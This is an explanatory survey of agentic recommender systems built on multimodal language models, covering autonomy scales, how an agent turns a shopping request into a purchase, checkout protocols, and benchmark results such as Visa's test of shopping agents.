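# Agentic recommender systems built on multimodal language models: autonomy, user control and the risks of delegated choice

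## What is an agentic recommender system?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of items, the few that a particular person is likely to want. Recommenders fill the home page of a video service, rank the products in an online shop and choose the next post in a social feed. For most of their history, they have only arranged the options and left the person to pick one. An agentic recommender also plans a series of steps, keeps a memory, uses tools such as search engines and shop databases, and may act on its own recommendation without a request at each step. When someone asks for running shoes, the most autonomous systems buy a pair instead of showing a page of options.

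Researchers use the word "agentic" loosely, for recommender systems that differ greatly in how they can affect a user's finances. Comparing these systems with ordinary recommenders makes the differences easier to see.

### From past behaviour to a ranked list

Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, gives a compact definition of the ordinary task. A recommender takes in a user u, a time t, the record of interactions between users and items up to t, and the items on offer at t that meet some condition s. Its output is R, a ranked list for that user at that time:

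(u, t, interactions up to t, s(items available at t)) → R

The condition may come from the user, such as a hotel in Lisbon for under €120 a night, or from habit, such as the groceries a household buys every week. Sun includes the time of the prediction in the definition because many experiments ignore it and train models on clicks that happened later.

Collaborative filtering, the classic way to learn from the record, assumes that people who behaved alike in the past will continue to do so. In one version, called matrix factorisation, the system gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. It multiplies a user's list by an item's list, entry by entry, adds up the results, and adjusts the numbers until these sums are close to the ratings already on record. Suppose a user's list is (0.9, 0.1). A film with (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, and a film with (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.18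 + 0.09 = 0.27. The system ranks the first film higher, though the user has seen neither and nobody has told the system what the numbers represent. Deep neural networks later took over much of this work, followed by large pre-trained models, as *Rethinking Recommendation Paradigms* (2026) recounts. The standard design became a pipeline in which several quick methods fetch candidates, and a coarse ranker, a fine ranker and a re-ranker then put them in order.

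The record holds clicks, purchases and minutes watched, but not what the person wanted, so engineers train the model on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person wanted. The choice of proxy depends on the business. Sun separates transaction-oriented recommenders, which companies tune for purchases and revenue, from content-oriented ones for videos, music and news, which companies tune for measures such as clicks and watch time. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Recommender Systems in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that such signals cannot distinguish a passing action from a lasting preference. For example, someone who buys a single pram for a colleague may then be shown prams for a month. More data of the same kind does not obviously help, since it would still lack people's reasons for clicking.

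### Multimodal language models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. A multimodal language model also takes in images, screenshots, audio or video. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes early models that could answer questions about a picture, read the text in it and interpret a table. Conventional recommenders rely on item numbers that mean nothing outside one platform, which Huang and colleagues count among the main limits of these systems. A multimodal model can instead use an item's description, reviews and photograph. In *The Future is Agentic*, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) give the example of a user who uploads a picture of a room and asks for furniture. One tool extracts the visual style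 from the picture, and a query to the catalogue then finds pieces that match the style and fit the space.

On its own, such a model still works by query and response: one input, one output. An agent works in a loop. It observes the state of the task, chooses an action, observes what the action changed, and chooses again. In Yao and colleagues' notation, the action a at step t comes from a policy π that depends on the current state s, and a transition function δ gives the next state:

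a(t) ~ π(a | s(t)),  s(t+1) = δ(s(t), a(t))

The important difference is who decides the order of the steps. In many earlier systems, developers set the sequence in advance and the model only filled in each stage, whereas in newer systems the model chooses the next step as it goes.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo turn this into a test for recommenders. A system is fully autonomous if it keeps track of the task and decides for itself whether to fetch more evidence, ask a question, revise the ranking, check a constraint or stop. A model that answers the prompt "recommend five movies for this user" fails the test, as does one that always retrieves product descriptions and then writes an explanation from them.

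Consider a request for a Mickey Mouse birthday party where the food must be gluten-free, the running example used by Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo. A fixed pipeline could handle it by searching for cakes, then decorations, then party favours, checking the set for theme and diet, and ranking it. This pipeline breaks the goal into parts, uses tools and keeps the gluten restriction in memory. But it will never ask the parent about diet before it starts searching, or go back to the decorations because the parent now wants a bigger cake. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo describe it as agentic in structure but non-autonomous in control, and they treat "agentic" as a matter of degree.

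### Two scales of autonomy

In March 2025, Huang and colleagues sorted recommenders into four levels. Level 0, the traditional recommender, applies fixed rules or collaborative filtering to past behaviour and returns its suggestions all at once. Level 1, the advanced recommender, uses deep learning and updates with new data and feedback, but its engineers fix the model structure. Level 2, which they call the intelligent recommender, asks clarifying questions, takes in images and behavioural signals, and adjusts immediately. Level 3, the agentic recommender, plans, keeps a long-term memory, updates itself from feedback, and makes suggestions before the user asks for any. They placed most existing research at Levels 1 and 2.

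"Autonomous decision-making" is one of their marks of Level 3, but it refers to decisions about how to recommend. In their formal definition, the recommendation function maps users, contexts and agents to a probability distribution over items, and the action module, which carries out the plan, selects from the same kind of distribution. Even at this top level, the output is a recommendation, so a system could meet the full definition without being able to buy anything for the user.

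The roadmap survey that Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) published in July as *Autonomous Information Seeking* uses a finer scale, and crosses it with a second classification by the role that the agent plays. It distinguishes three paradigms:

- The agent assists the recommender. It interprets a request in plain language, say, or looks up evidence, while a conventional model still produces the final ranking.
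- The agent is the recommender. It runs the process from request to answer, and conventional models survive only as tools for it to call.
- The agent simulates the user. It produces clicks, ratings and complaints so that engineers can train or test a recommender without real people. One such system, Agent4Rec, put 1,000 simulated users through a film recommender page by page.

*A Survey on LLM-powered Agents for Recommender Systems*, by Peng, Liu and colleagues, had already divided the field three ways, partly by which component a method improves. Lin and colleagues divide it by who is in control, which is more useful for thinking about delegation, though this is again control over the list.

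Their scale of autonomy runs from L0 to L6. Systems rank higher if they make longer plans, have deeper memory, hold more flexible dialogue and adapt better. The table compares this scale with the four levels, but the match is approximate because the two groups did not design their scales to fit each other.

| Lin and colleagues | What the system does | Nearest level in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
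| L0, passive | Ranks a fixed catalogue | 0 and 1 |
| L1, conversational | Chats over a few turns | 2 |
| L2, retrieval-augmented | Looks up evidence before it answers | 2 |
| L3, tool-driven | Selects and calls tools in short chains | Between 2 and 3 |
| L4, single-agent planner | Plans, acts, checks and corrects itself | 3 |
| L5, multi-agent | Splits the work among specialist agents | 3 |
| L6, society of agents | Conceptual endpoint | None |

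The finer scale distinguishes architectures better, which makes it more useful for a survey. Lin and colleagues counted about 30 relevant papers from 2024 and about 90 from 2025, and L4 systems made up more than 40% of the literature they reviewed up to March 2026. They excluded work that used language models only to extract features, so this figure is a share of research on agents and is weak evidence about the recommenders that companies run. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Lin and colleagues name RecMind, an early language-model recommender, as an example of an agent that assists, but later discuss it among the agents that are themselves the recommender.

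A more serious limitation is that neither scale has a level for whether the system may take actions such as adding to a cart, reserving or scheduling, which is probably what the user cares about most. Going from L4 to L5 adds agents but no permission to act. Lin and colleagues list these actions among those an agent might take, but only "when in scope", and they stress that many current systems still return ranked items.

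### Initiative and the authority to commit

The term "agentic" conflates two properties of a system. One is initiative, or how much the system does unprompted. The other is its authority to commit the user to something that is hard to undo, such as a payment, a booking or a contract.

Work on AI agents in general comes closer to the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers measure autonomy in at least three ways: by the agent's performance, by the agent's role towards the user, or by the user's role towards the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the user's role to define five levels. At the first, the user is an operator who directs every action. The user then becomes a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise, an approver who authorises actions in risky situations, and finally an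 observer who can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation.

An agent at the approver level has to seek the user's consent for consequential actions, but on a single scale of autonomy, initiative and authority still increase together. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to start a task from the authority to carry it out. Recommenders need a similar separation, but between actions that commit the user and actions that don't, because much of the work in carrying out a task, such as searching forty hotel sites, is harmless.

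A playlist that updates itself every Monday scores high on initiative because nobody asks it to update. It also involves a small delegated choice, since the system picks the songs instead of the listener. But it commits the listener to nothing, and the listener can skip a bad song with one press of a button. An ordinary collaborative filter can run such a playlist, which would put it at L0.

A chatbot that suggests hotels gives the user a shortlist only when asked. It may use a planner, several searchers and a critic to evaluate the candidates, which is enough to qualify as L5. But the user still reads the list and makes the booking, so the system has no authority to commit to one.

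An assistant that has the user's card details and is asked to book the cheapest three-star hotel near the station could be a much simpler system than the chatbot, with one search, one sort by price and one payment. Its initiative is low, since it acts on an explicit request, but it can leave the user with a non-refundable room in the wrong town, which neither of the other systems can do. If it also has a standing instruction to rebook cancelled flights, and does so while the user sleeps, its initiative is high as well.

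Commitment also has degrees. An agent can fill a cart without buying anything, or make a reservation with free cancellation, which binds the user only weakly. The most common intermediate arrangement is an approval step, where the agent must stop until the user confirms. The agent can't commit the user on its own, but it still picks the option, and the user only accepts or rejects it. How much this protects users depends on whether they read what they approve, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the level where users approve an agent's actions.

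### Platform-side and user-side agents

Agents also differ in whom they act for. A platform-side agent runs inside the recommender of a shop, feed or streaming service. A user-side agent is an assistant that acts for one person across many platforms and receives their recommendations in that person's place. Sun draws this distinction and reserves the term "agentic recommender systems" for the platform-side kind. Examples of the user-side kind are general assistants such as ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw. They can operate a shop's website through its ordinary buttons and menus or, if the shop permits it, exchange data directly with the shop's computers.

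The two kinds have access to different information. A platform has its own stock and its own record of the user. A user-side agent can query several platforms at once and draw on the user's history with all of them. Sun writes the result as

R̃ = f(lists from all platforms, g, h)

where g is the user's goal, h is the evidence from the user's behaviour across platforms, and f is whatever procedure the agent uses to combine and re-rank the lists. Since f produces a ranking, a user-side agent is itself a recommender, one whose raw material is the output of other recommenders. That is a good reason to use "agentic recommender" for both kinds, even though Sun does not.

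The ordinary task has no goal g, so the system has to guess a person's purpose from their behaviour. Adding the goal does not remove the need for proxies. In one of Sun's examples, a person wants a light laptop with a long battery life. The agent turns this into a laptop under 1.2 kg, with at least 16 hours of battery, from one of three brands, while the platform pursues sales and revenue. The agent's constraints are a proxy for what the person wants, as clicks were in the ordinary task. The person can read these constraints, but they leave out anything the person did not think to mention.

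Sun defines the user-side agent as one that acts exclusively for its user. How closely real products match this definition is an empirical question, because the company that operates the assistant has to earn money from it somehow. The side an agent is on also doesn't determine how much authority it has. A shop's own assistant may be able to place an order, while a user-side assistant may only provide a shortlist.

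With user-side agents, the reader of a platform's recommendation may not be a person. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take a strong position in the title of their paper, *Recommender Systems Should Now Be Designed Towards Agents*. Sun expects a more limited change, in which agents take over shopping and booking because the value lies in the outcome. People will still watch their own videos, because nobody can enjoy a film on someone else's behalf. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) allows for both with a "delegation spectrum", which orders decisions by how much of each a person can hand over.

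### Is the category new?

Conventional recommenders already do much of what definitions of agentic ones describe. One survey manuscript credited agentic recommenders with four core abilities: anticipation, initiative, self-improvement and strategic planning. A peer reviewer replied, in comments that are now public, that the first three already exist to a considerable extent in conventional systems and that strategic planning has a counterpart in the multi-stage pipeline.

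The reviewer seems to be right about the first three. A video feed predicts what its viewer will want, refreshes without a request and retrains on the previous day's clicks. Huang and colleagues include proactive suggestions and continuous self-evolution among the marks of Level 3, and if those were enough, the Monday playlist could reasonably be placed at the top of their scale. *Rethinking Recommendation Paradigms* also extends the label to platforms whose internal modules become agents and improve themselves. Such a system could leave its users with no more power to delegate than before.

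The comparison between planning and pipelines is weaker. A pipeline's engineers fix the order of its stages in advance, and it runs them in that order for every request. It cannot detect halfway through that the user's dietary restrictions are missing and stop to ask for them. A system that plans chooses its steps during the task, which is a real difference and the one Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's test identifies.

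It is less clear whether the difference improves the recommendations. In a pilot study on Amazon shopping data, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo tested how well systems ranked the item a user would choose next. They compared a single call to a language model with pipelines of several agents, giving all of them the same user histories, candidate items and prompts. On representative samples the single call was Pareto-efficient, meaning no alternative beat it on one measure without doing worse on another. The extra agents helped mainly for users with very varied histories. This is evidence against the idea that adding agents improves ranking. It is weaker evidence about the birthday party, because the study varied only the structure of the pipelines and held their autonomy fixed, and because conventional recommenders were already good at predicting the next purchase.

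The same reviewer asked where agents would be useful, and doubted that they would be on short-video platforms, where people already get an endless stream of videos with almost no effort. Sun's division between content and transactions supports this doubt. The case for agents is strongest when a person has a goal with several constraints, would otherwise have to visit several sites, and cares more about the result than the browsing.

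Agentic recommender systems, then, are new in fewer ways than the label suggests. A user can state a goal in ordinary language, and the system can work out the steps as it goes, search beyond a single platform's catalogue and take an action instead of returning a list. The ability to act matters most to the user, who can scroll past a bad suggestion in a list, whereas an agent that can pay may spend the money before anyone checks its choice.

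## How does the agent get from a request to a choice?

Suppose someone types "buy me a reliable laptop for work, under $1,000" and leaves the rest to an agent. The agent has to look up its records on this person, turn the sentence into conditions that a program can check, collect candidates, read about them, compare them and pick one. Then it pays and stores the outcome. Only the price limit is already in a form that a shop's database can use. "Reliable" and "for work" need interpretation, and a mistake there affects every later step.

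### Profile and memory

Huang and colleagues split an agentic recommender into four modules. A profile module describes the user, a memory module keeps past events, a planning module works out the current situation and a strategy for it, and an action module delivers the choice. For a user u at time t, the profile P and the memory M are

P(u,t) = f(H(u,t), C(u,t), X(u,t); θ_P)
M(u,t) = g(H(u,t), C(u,t); θ_M)

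Here H is the user's record of interactions, C is context such as the time of day, X is any signal from outside the platform, and each θ stands for what the system has learned from data. The two formulas take nearly the same inputs because the modules differ mainly in what they keep. The profile module keeps a running summary, while the memory module keeps recent events in a short-term store and broader patterns of behaviour in a long-term one.

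Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo divide memory more finely, into working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory. In the laptop case, working memory would hold the models the person has turned down this afternoon. Episodic memory might record that they returned a laptop two years ago because of its noisy fan, semantic memory might record that they use two external monitors, and procedural memory might hold the routine of sending parcels to the office. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that stale memories can contaminate later rankings. For example, someone who wanted a 17-inch screen when they worked from home may now commute by train, and an agent that relied on the old preference would favour laptops that are awkward to carry.

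Because Huang and colleagues' formulas specify the inputs but not the functions f and g, they can describe almost any system and offer little guidance on how to build one.

### From a sentence to conditions

Sun adds the person's stated goal, g, to the ordinary ranking task:

(e, t, g, interactions of users and agents up to t, s(items available at t, g)) → R

The requester e is now either the person or the agent they have authorised. The goal g appears twice, as a separate input and inside s, the condition for which items are eligible. The record of past behaviour also combines the person's actions with the agent's, which becomes important after the purchase. People browsing for themselves can leave g vague or unspoken, but an agent that queries a shop's database has to write it down, for example as "maximise battery life, price under $1,000".

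*MMShopBench* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter format for what the agent has to write. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, built the test from the logs of a shopping assistant that real customers use. They split each request into a purchase intent and mandatory attributes. A product passes only if the available evidence supports the intent and every attribute, so a missing fact counts as a failure.

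Under this rule, the intent is a laptop suitable for work, and one mandatory attribute is a price below $1,000. But a catalogue has no field for "reliable". The agent could interpret "reliable" as a three-year warranty, an average rating above 4.5, a model from a maker's business range or a low repair rate. These interpretations are all defensible and can lead to different laptops.

An agent that acts on a shopper's opening message may miss requirements that the shopper would state later. In the 289 conversations that Hao and colleagues kept from the Alibaba logs, shoppers typically took until the fourth turn to state all their requirements, and one took until the twelfth. The researchers sampled only conversations with several turns, so these figures don't measure how often a single sentence is enough.

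The obvious way to reduce a mismatch between a person's request and their goal is to ask questions, but answering each one takes some of the effort the person wanted to save. Sun treats the right amount of asking as an open research problem, which is to find the shortest dialogue that brings the mismatch below a measurable threshold. A short dialogue may not be enough for some buyers since, as Sun notes, many people do not know exactly what they need or prefer.

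### Gathering candidates

The agent searches once it has written down its conditions. Hao and colleagues gave their agent a frozen catalogue of 100,000 products and two search tools. The text tool returns up to ten products per query using BM25, a standard method that scores a listing by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A search for "reliable laptop" therefore favours sellers who put "reliable" in the title. A capable agent would search for the warranty or the product range instead, which is one reason it has to interpret the request before searching.

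A user-side agent repeats the search across several shops and merges the lists. It still depends on what the shops return, and each shop has already ordered its list to suit its own objectives.

The request also reveals information about the user. Sun expects platforms to try to infer the user's wider situation from the goal the agent submits. An agent that sends "under $1,000" to a shop discloses the buyer's maximum price. It could instead ask for business laptops and filter by price itself, but it would then have to read more results.

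### What images add

Laptop listings usually give the processor, memory and weight as text. Photographs can show details the seller did not write down, such as the style of the case, the layout of the keyboard and ports, or the condition of the keys and lid on a refurbished machine.

How much pictures help depends on the product and the question. *EcomMMMU* (2025) identifies the cases that need pictures by giving eight strong language models only the text of each example. An example counts as dependent on vision if at least six of the models answer wrongly. Other examples needed no picture. *Beyond Text* (2026) compares product search with and without images, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system orders the top ten results. Images raised the score only slightly, by 0.023 for queries that named a colour, material or finish and by 0.013 for queries that named a brand. A search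 for a reliable work laptop is closer to the kind that text can handle, so pictures probably matter more for checking candidates than for finding them.

The choice of picture matters too. *CatalogAgent* (2026) describes a system that infers product attributes for a catalogue. In its example, whether a handbag can hold a device becomes clear only from secondary photographs that show the inside or compare sizes. For boots, the main photograph and the text are often enough to identify the style. The system therefore sends each kind of attribute either to a text-only model or to a multimodal one with the most useful images. Once the system has filled in an attribute, a later agent can use that information without opening the photograph.

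Users can also supply pictures. Someone might photograph their desk and ask for "one like this, but lighter". A search on the whole photograph could match the lamp or the wood grain, so Hao and colleagues' agent uses the conversation so far to select a rectangle around the relevant object and compares only that crop with the catalogue's photographs. If the results look wrong, it can select a different region. Every image also keeps a permanent number, so the agent can return to the desk photograph several turns later.

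### Comparing and choosing

An agent can find a suitable product and still fail to recommend it. Hao and colleagues added a checking stage for this reason. After the search ends, the system collects every product that any search returned, together with the agent's provisional picks F. For each one it assembles the title, main photograph, attributes, variant labels and any text inside the detail images. The model then checks each product against the conditions it inferred earlier, and the products that pass form a set S. The final list has three parts, in this order:

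(picks in F that passed), (other products that passed), (picks in F that did not pass)

The system then keeps only the first K items on the list. If the agent picked laptops 1, 2 and 3, and the check confirmed 2, 3 and 7, the new order would be 2, 3, 7, 1. With K = 3, laptop 1 drops out.

This works well for a shortlist but needs another rule before the agent is allowed to buy anything. If no product passes, the original picks stay at the top, and an agent that always bought the first item would buy a laptop it had failed to verify. The benchmark does not test this situation, because Hao and colleagues removed every case where they could find no suitable product on the platform. The check also relies on the agent's reading of the request. If the agent took "reliable" to mean "highly rated", the check will only confirm that a product is highly rated.

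In Huang and colleagues' account, the agent should choose the policy π_a, its rule for selecting items in each situation, that maximises expected user utility:

max over π_a of E[ U(u, R(u,e,a)) | π_a ]

U measures how good the recommendation R is for user u in context e. Suppose laptop A has a 70% chance of suiting the person, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance of failing them, worth −5. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Laptop B is worth only 8 points if it suits them and the same −5 if it fails, but it has a 90% chance of suiting them. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.7, so the agent should buy B.

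The arithmetic is easy once somebody has supplied the points, but nobody observes U, so the person cannot simply enter its value. A laptop's reliability, for example, becomes apparent over years, long after the agent has chosen, and even then the person learns nothing about the laptops they didn't buy. Any working system therefore has to maximise something other than U.

### Three goals in one purchase

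The substitutes can lead to different choices even when every candidate satisfies the request. In Sun's example of a badly delegated goal, an agent told to buy "a reliable laptop for work" chooses the cheapest machine with decent reviews and ignores weight, looks and brand. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| Laptop | Price | Weight | Average rating | Shop's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
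| A | $649 | 2.3 kg | 4.4 | $40 |
| B | $899 | 1.2 kg | 4.6 | $70 |
| C | $989 | 1.6 kg | 4.3 | $160 |

An agent whose rule is "under $1,000, rated at least 4.3, cheapest first" buys A. The person would have chosen B because they carry a laptop to work every day, but they never mentioned weight. A shop that ranks by profit margin puts C at the top. If the agent opens only the first few results of a long list, the shop's ranking may determine whether it reads about B.

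Better constraints would bring the agent's choice closer to what the person wants. Adding "under 1.5 kg" is enough to select B here, but the next purchase will have its own unstated condition. Adding constraints also doesn't change the shop's objective, though the shop's ranking has less influence on the result if the agent checks every candidate.

### What built systems optimise

Most of these components existed in earlier research systems. Huang and colleagues' InteRecAgent used a language model as the controller and gave it tools for looking up information, retrieving items and ranking them. The tools worked on a shared pool of candidates. Before each new step, RecMind reviewed all the paths it had already explored. Companies now run systems based on these designs on live traffic.

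*Probe-then-Plan* (2026) describes the planner behind AI search at JD.com, a large Chinese online shop. A planner that can't see the shop's current results may send queries that the stock cannot satisfy, while repeated searching makes the customer wait. JD.com's system therefore runs a quick search first, then plans from a snapshot of the results. Simple queries take a faster route. JD.com's engineers trained the planner to raise conversion, the rate at which visitors buy.

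In a two-week trial on 10% of traffic, conversion rose by 0.89% and sales value by 0.57%, relative to an existing planner that did not look before planning. Among the complex requests that used the new model, the gains were 4.10% and 2.59%. Planning took less than 0.7 seconds for 99% of complex queries, and JD.com then deployed the system in full. The trial compared two language-model planners, so it is good evidence for looking before planning, but it didn't test whether planning beats an ordinary search engine. Higher conversion suggests that more people found something they were willing to buy, but it is weak evidence that they were still satisfied with it a year later.

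*SR-Agent* (2026) presents a platform-side agent that never talks to the shopper. A simulated user reviews ranked lists from live traffic and flags poor ones. The agent groups these cases, diagnoses the problems, looks up how it handled similar ones, and proposes changes to the ranking strategy from a fixed set of permitted actions. Its memory therefore stores the recommender's faults and repairs, unlike Huang and colleagues' memory module, which stores information about a person. In a one-month live test, clicks, browsing depth, orders and sales value all rose. The evaluation counts deeper browsing as a better experience, which may be right for someone who enjoys looking around, but a person who delegated the purchase to avoid browsing would see it as a drawback.

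Unlike the other two, the Alibaba agent is scored in testing against requirements that human annotators drew from the conversation. These requirements are closer to the shopper's interests than sales value is, but they are still a proxy, because the annotators could only work from what the shopper had written or shown.

### Screens and structured data

A user-side agent can reach a shop through its web pages or through an interface built for programs, and the route affects accuracy and cost.

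In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) compared four ways for agents to use online shops, with the same tasks for each. They set up four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers and ran agents on four language models from 2025. One agent clicked links and filled in forms on ordinary web pages (HTML). Another queried a search engine that had indexed all the pages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A third called each shop's own search and checkout functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The last sent plain-language questions to a standard "ask" function at each shop (NLWeb).

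Their accuracy measure, F1, combines the share of returned offers that are correct with the share of correct offers that the agent returned. A perfect score is 1.

| Route | All tasks | Specific product | Vague request | Cheapest offer | Cart and checkout | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 | $0.10 | 50 s |
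| MCP | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.92 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.91 | $0.10 | 53 s |

Overall, the structured routes were more accurate and about five times as fast, but their advantage came from clearly specified tasks and from checkout. On vague requests, such as "a reliable laptop for work", the HTML agent did slightly better than two of the three alternatives. Structured access helps the agent carry out a purchase but does little to help it work out what the person meant. Using a stronger model helped more. GPT-5 with the search index scored 0.82 on vague requests, against an average of 0.61 for that route. Current models are stronger still, so the absolute scores are out of date and the gap between routes may have changed.

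The HTML agent in this study read the accessibility tree, a text outline of a page's elements that screen readers also use. Steiner and colleagues had switched off its vision because adding screenshots to the outline had lowered performance in earlier experiments on the same shops. That result doesn't count against using product photographs, which provide evidence about the laptop. Screenshots mostly help the agent find the right button, which the outline already does, so they are most useful when the outline is missing or wrong. They also expose the agent to a layout that the shop designed to persuade people, with highlighted offers and countdown timers.

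A great advantage of working through web pages is that the shop doesn't have to do anything. Structured access needs the shop's cooperation, and without a common standard, each assistant needs a separate connection to each shop. Fifty assistants and fifty shops would need 2,500 connections (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers, is meant to reduce this to one profile per shop and one client per assistant, or 100 profiles and clients in total in the same example.

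Adoption was still low in September 2026, when Rijo put the number of sites using the protocol at 26. In October, US merchants could use Google's version of the checkout only after Google selected them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*. So for now, an agent that relied on the protocol alone would miss most of the laptops on sale.

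Some shops combine the two approaches. Shopify, which provides the software for many online shops, has put tools for agents inside its ordinary checkout pages (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). An agent can visit the page in a browser, call these tools to update the order, and place it once the buyer confirms.

### Paying

The protocol's checkout is a short exchange of data, which *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) demonstrates with a flower shop. The shop publishes a profile at a fixed location on its website, listing what an agent can do there and which payment services the shop accepts. The agent reads the profile and sends an order for a bouquet. The shop opens a checkout session and returns an identifier, the price and a status that means the order is ready to complete.

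Prices are in whole cents, which avoids rounding errors. The $35 bouquet appears as 3500, and a 10% discount code brings it to 3150. Each request also carries a key that lets the shop recognise a repeat, so it can avoid creating a second order when a request is resent after a dropped connection.

One laptop model name can cover several amounts of memory and storage. EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026) reports that a March 2026 update to the protocol lets agents retrieve variants, stock levels and prices. This protects against ordering the wrong version, but the seller's claims, such as battery life, can still be false.

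ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released on 13 November 2026, works differently because it gives the agent a way to pay that shops can accept with their existing systems. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes how the company's agents can pay without access to the user's card details. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use the wallet, through personal agents called dots. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) sets out the steps. The user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint, and the wallet substitutes a payment token for the card number. Every purchase therefore needs the user's approval for now, though OpenAI expects to give agents more control over time.

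An approved purchase can still fail because some retailers ban agents and a shop's fraud filters may block a legitimate one (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The agent may then have to go back to its second choice for reasons unrelated to the laptop.

The payment route can also affect the choice earlier, when the agent ranks merchants. OpenAI's first attempt at shopping, Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025 and passed each order to the merchant, who could accept or decline it. According to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT could rank one that supported Instant Checkout higher, on the grounds that this improved the user's experience. Price and availability also affected the ranking. OpenAI soon moved away from the feature, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets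 AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Still, a ranking of this kind could put a convenient checkout ahead of a slightly better offer elsewhere.

### Storing the outcome

After the purchase, the system updates its picture of the person. Huang and colleagues write the update as

P(u,t+1) = P(u,t) + η · ΔP(u,t)

ΔP is the change that recent interactions suggest, and η sets how much of that change the system adopts. Suppose the profile scores the person's liking for a brand at 0.40, and the system treats a purchase as evidence for a score of 1. The suggested change is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. With η = 0.2, the new score is 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52. A large η helps the profile adjust quickly to a real change, such as a new job, but it also lets one unusual purchase distort the profile. A small η reduces that distortion but makes the profile slower to reflect real changes.

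Delegation makes a purchase weaker evidence of preference, which the formula does not show. A person who clicks on an item in a list is choosing among visible alternatives, whereas a purchase by the agent partly records the agent's earlier guess. If the agent bought the brand because the profile slightly favoured it, and then counts the purchase as a sign of preference, the score rises to 0.52, and a second such purchase raises it to about 0.62, though the person may never have cared about the brand. Sun's definition pools the interactions of users and agents, so a system built on it would need to track who made each choice and give the agent's choices less weight.

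After a sale, the commerce protocol sends the agent updates about the order, which can correct the record. A return is strong evidence that something went wrong. The lack of a return is much harder to interpret, because someone who keeps a disappointing laptop to avoid the hassle of sending it back leaves the same record as someone who is delighted with it.

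## How often does the agent choose what the person wanted?

In autumn 2026 the payments company Visa tested 22 personal agents, each running on a different AI model, on 15 shopping trips such as buying a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. The agents succeeded 57% of the time. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a success as a purchase that matched the shopper's needs, or at least a suitable suggestion. Visa (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which an agent passed only if it uncovered every requirement the customer had and then bought a product that met them all, or bought nothing if no product did.

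An agent therefore failed if it bought the right television without asking about the budget. Visa wanted to exclude lucky guesses, which makes sense for judging an agent's method. But more than 57% of shoppers might have ended up with a suitable product.

### Inside the Visa test

*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the customer was also an AI agent. Visa gave the customer agent a list of requirements, and it volunteered only some of them. In one scenario, the customer wants a new television, mentions a brand that a relative recommended, and has a membership with a particular supplier. The shopping agent has to ask about the rest, including the budget, the video format of the family's recordings and whether the set will be used for gaming.

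Each model attempted every scenario three times, for 45 runs per model and 990 in total. According to Roberts, one of Google's Gemini models and one of Meta's models tied for first place, each passing 82% of its runs. A Claude model from Anthropic came third with 76%, and OpenAI's highest-placed model came sixth with 64%. The worst model passed 28.9%.

The agents were also inconsistent. A model passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. This figure would have been 57% if each model always passed or always failed a given scenario, and 19% if every run had an independent 57% chance of success. The actual figure lies between these, so chance played a considerable part, and one good purchase is weak evidence that the same agent will get the next one right. A week later, *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026) reported slightly lower figures from Visa's launch in Taiwan, with 56.6%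 of runs passing and 33% for three passes out of three.

In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the agent still bought something, which would have cost the customer money. The agent may have chosen some suitable products on little evidence, but Visa does not separate these purchases from the wrong ones.

The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this gap follows from the pass rule, which required an agent to uncover every requirement. The five models with the highest cost per run passed 67.1% of their runs, against 50.2% for the five cheapest.

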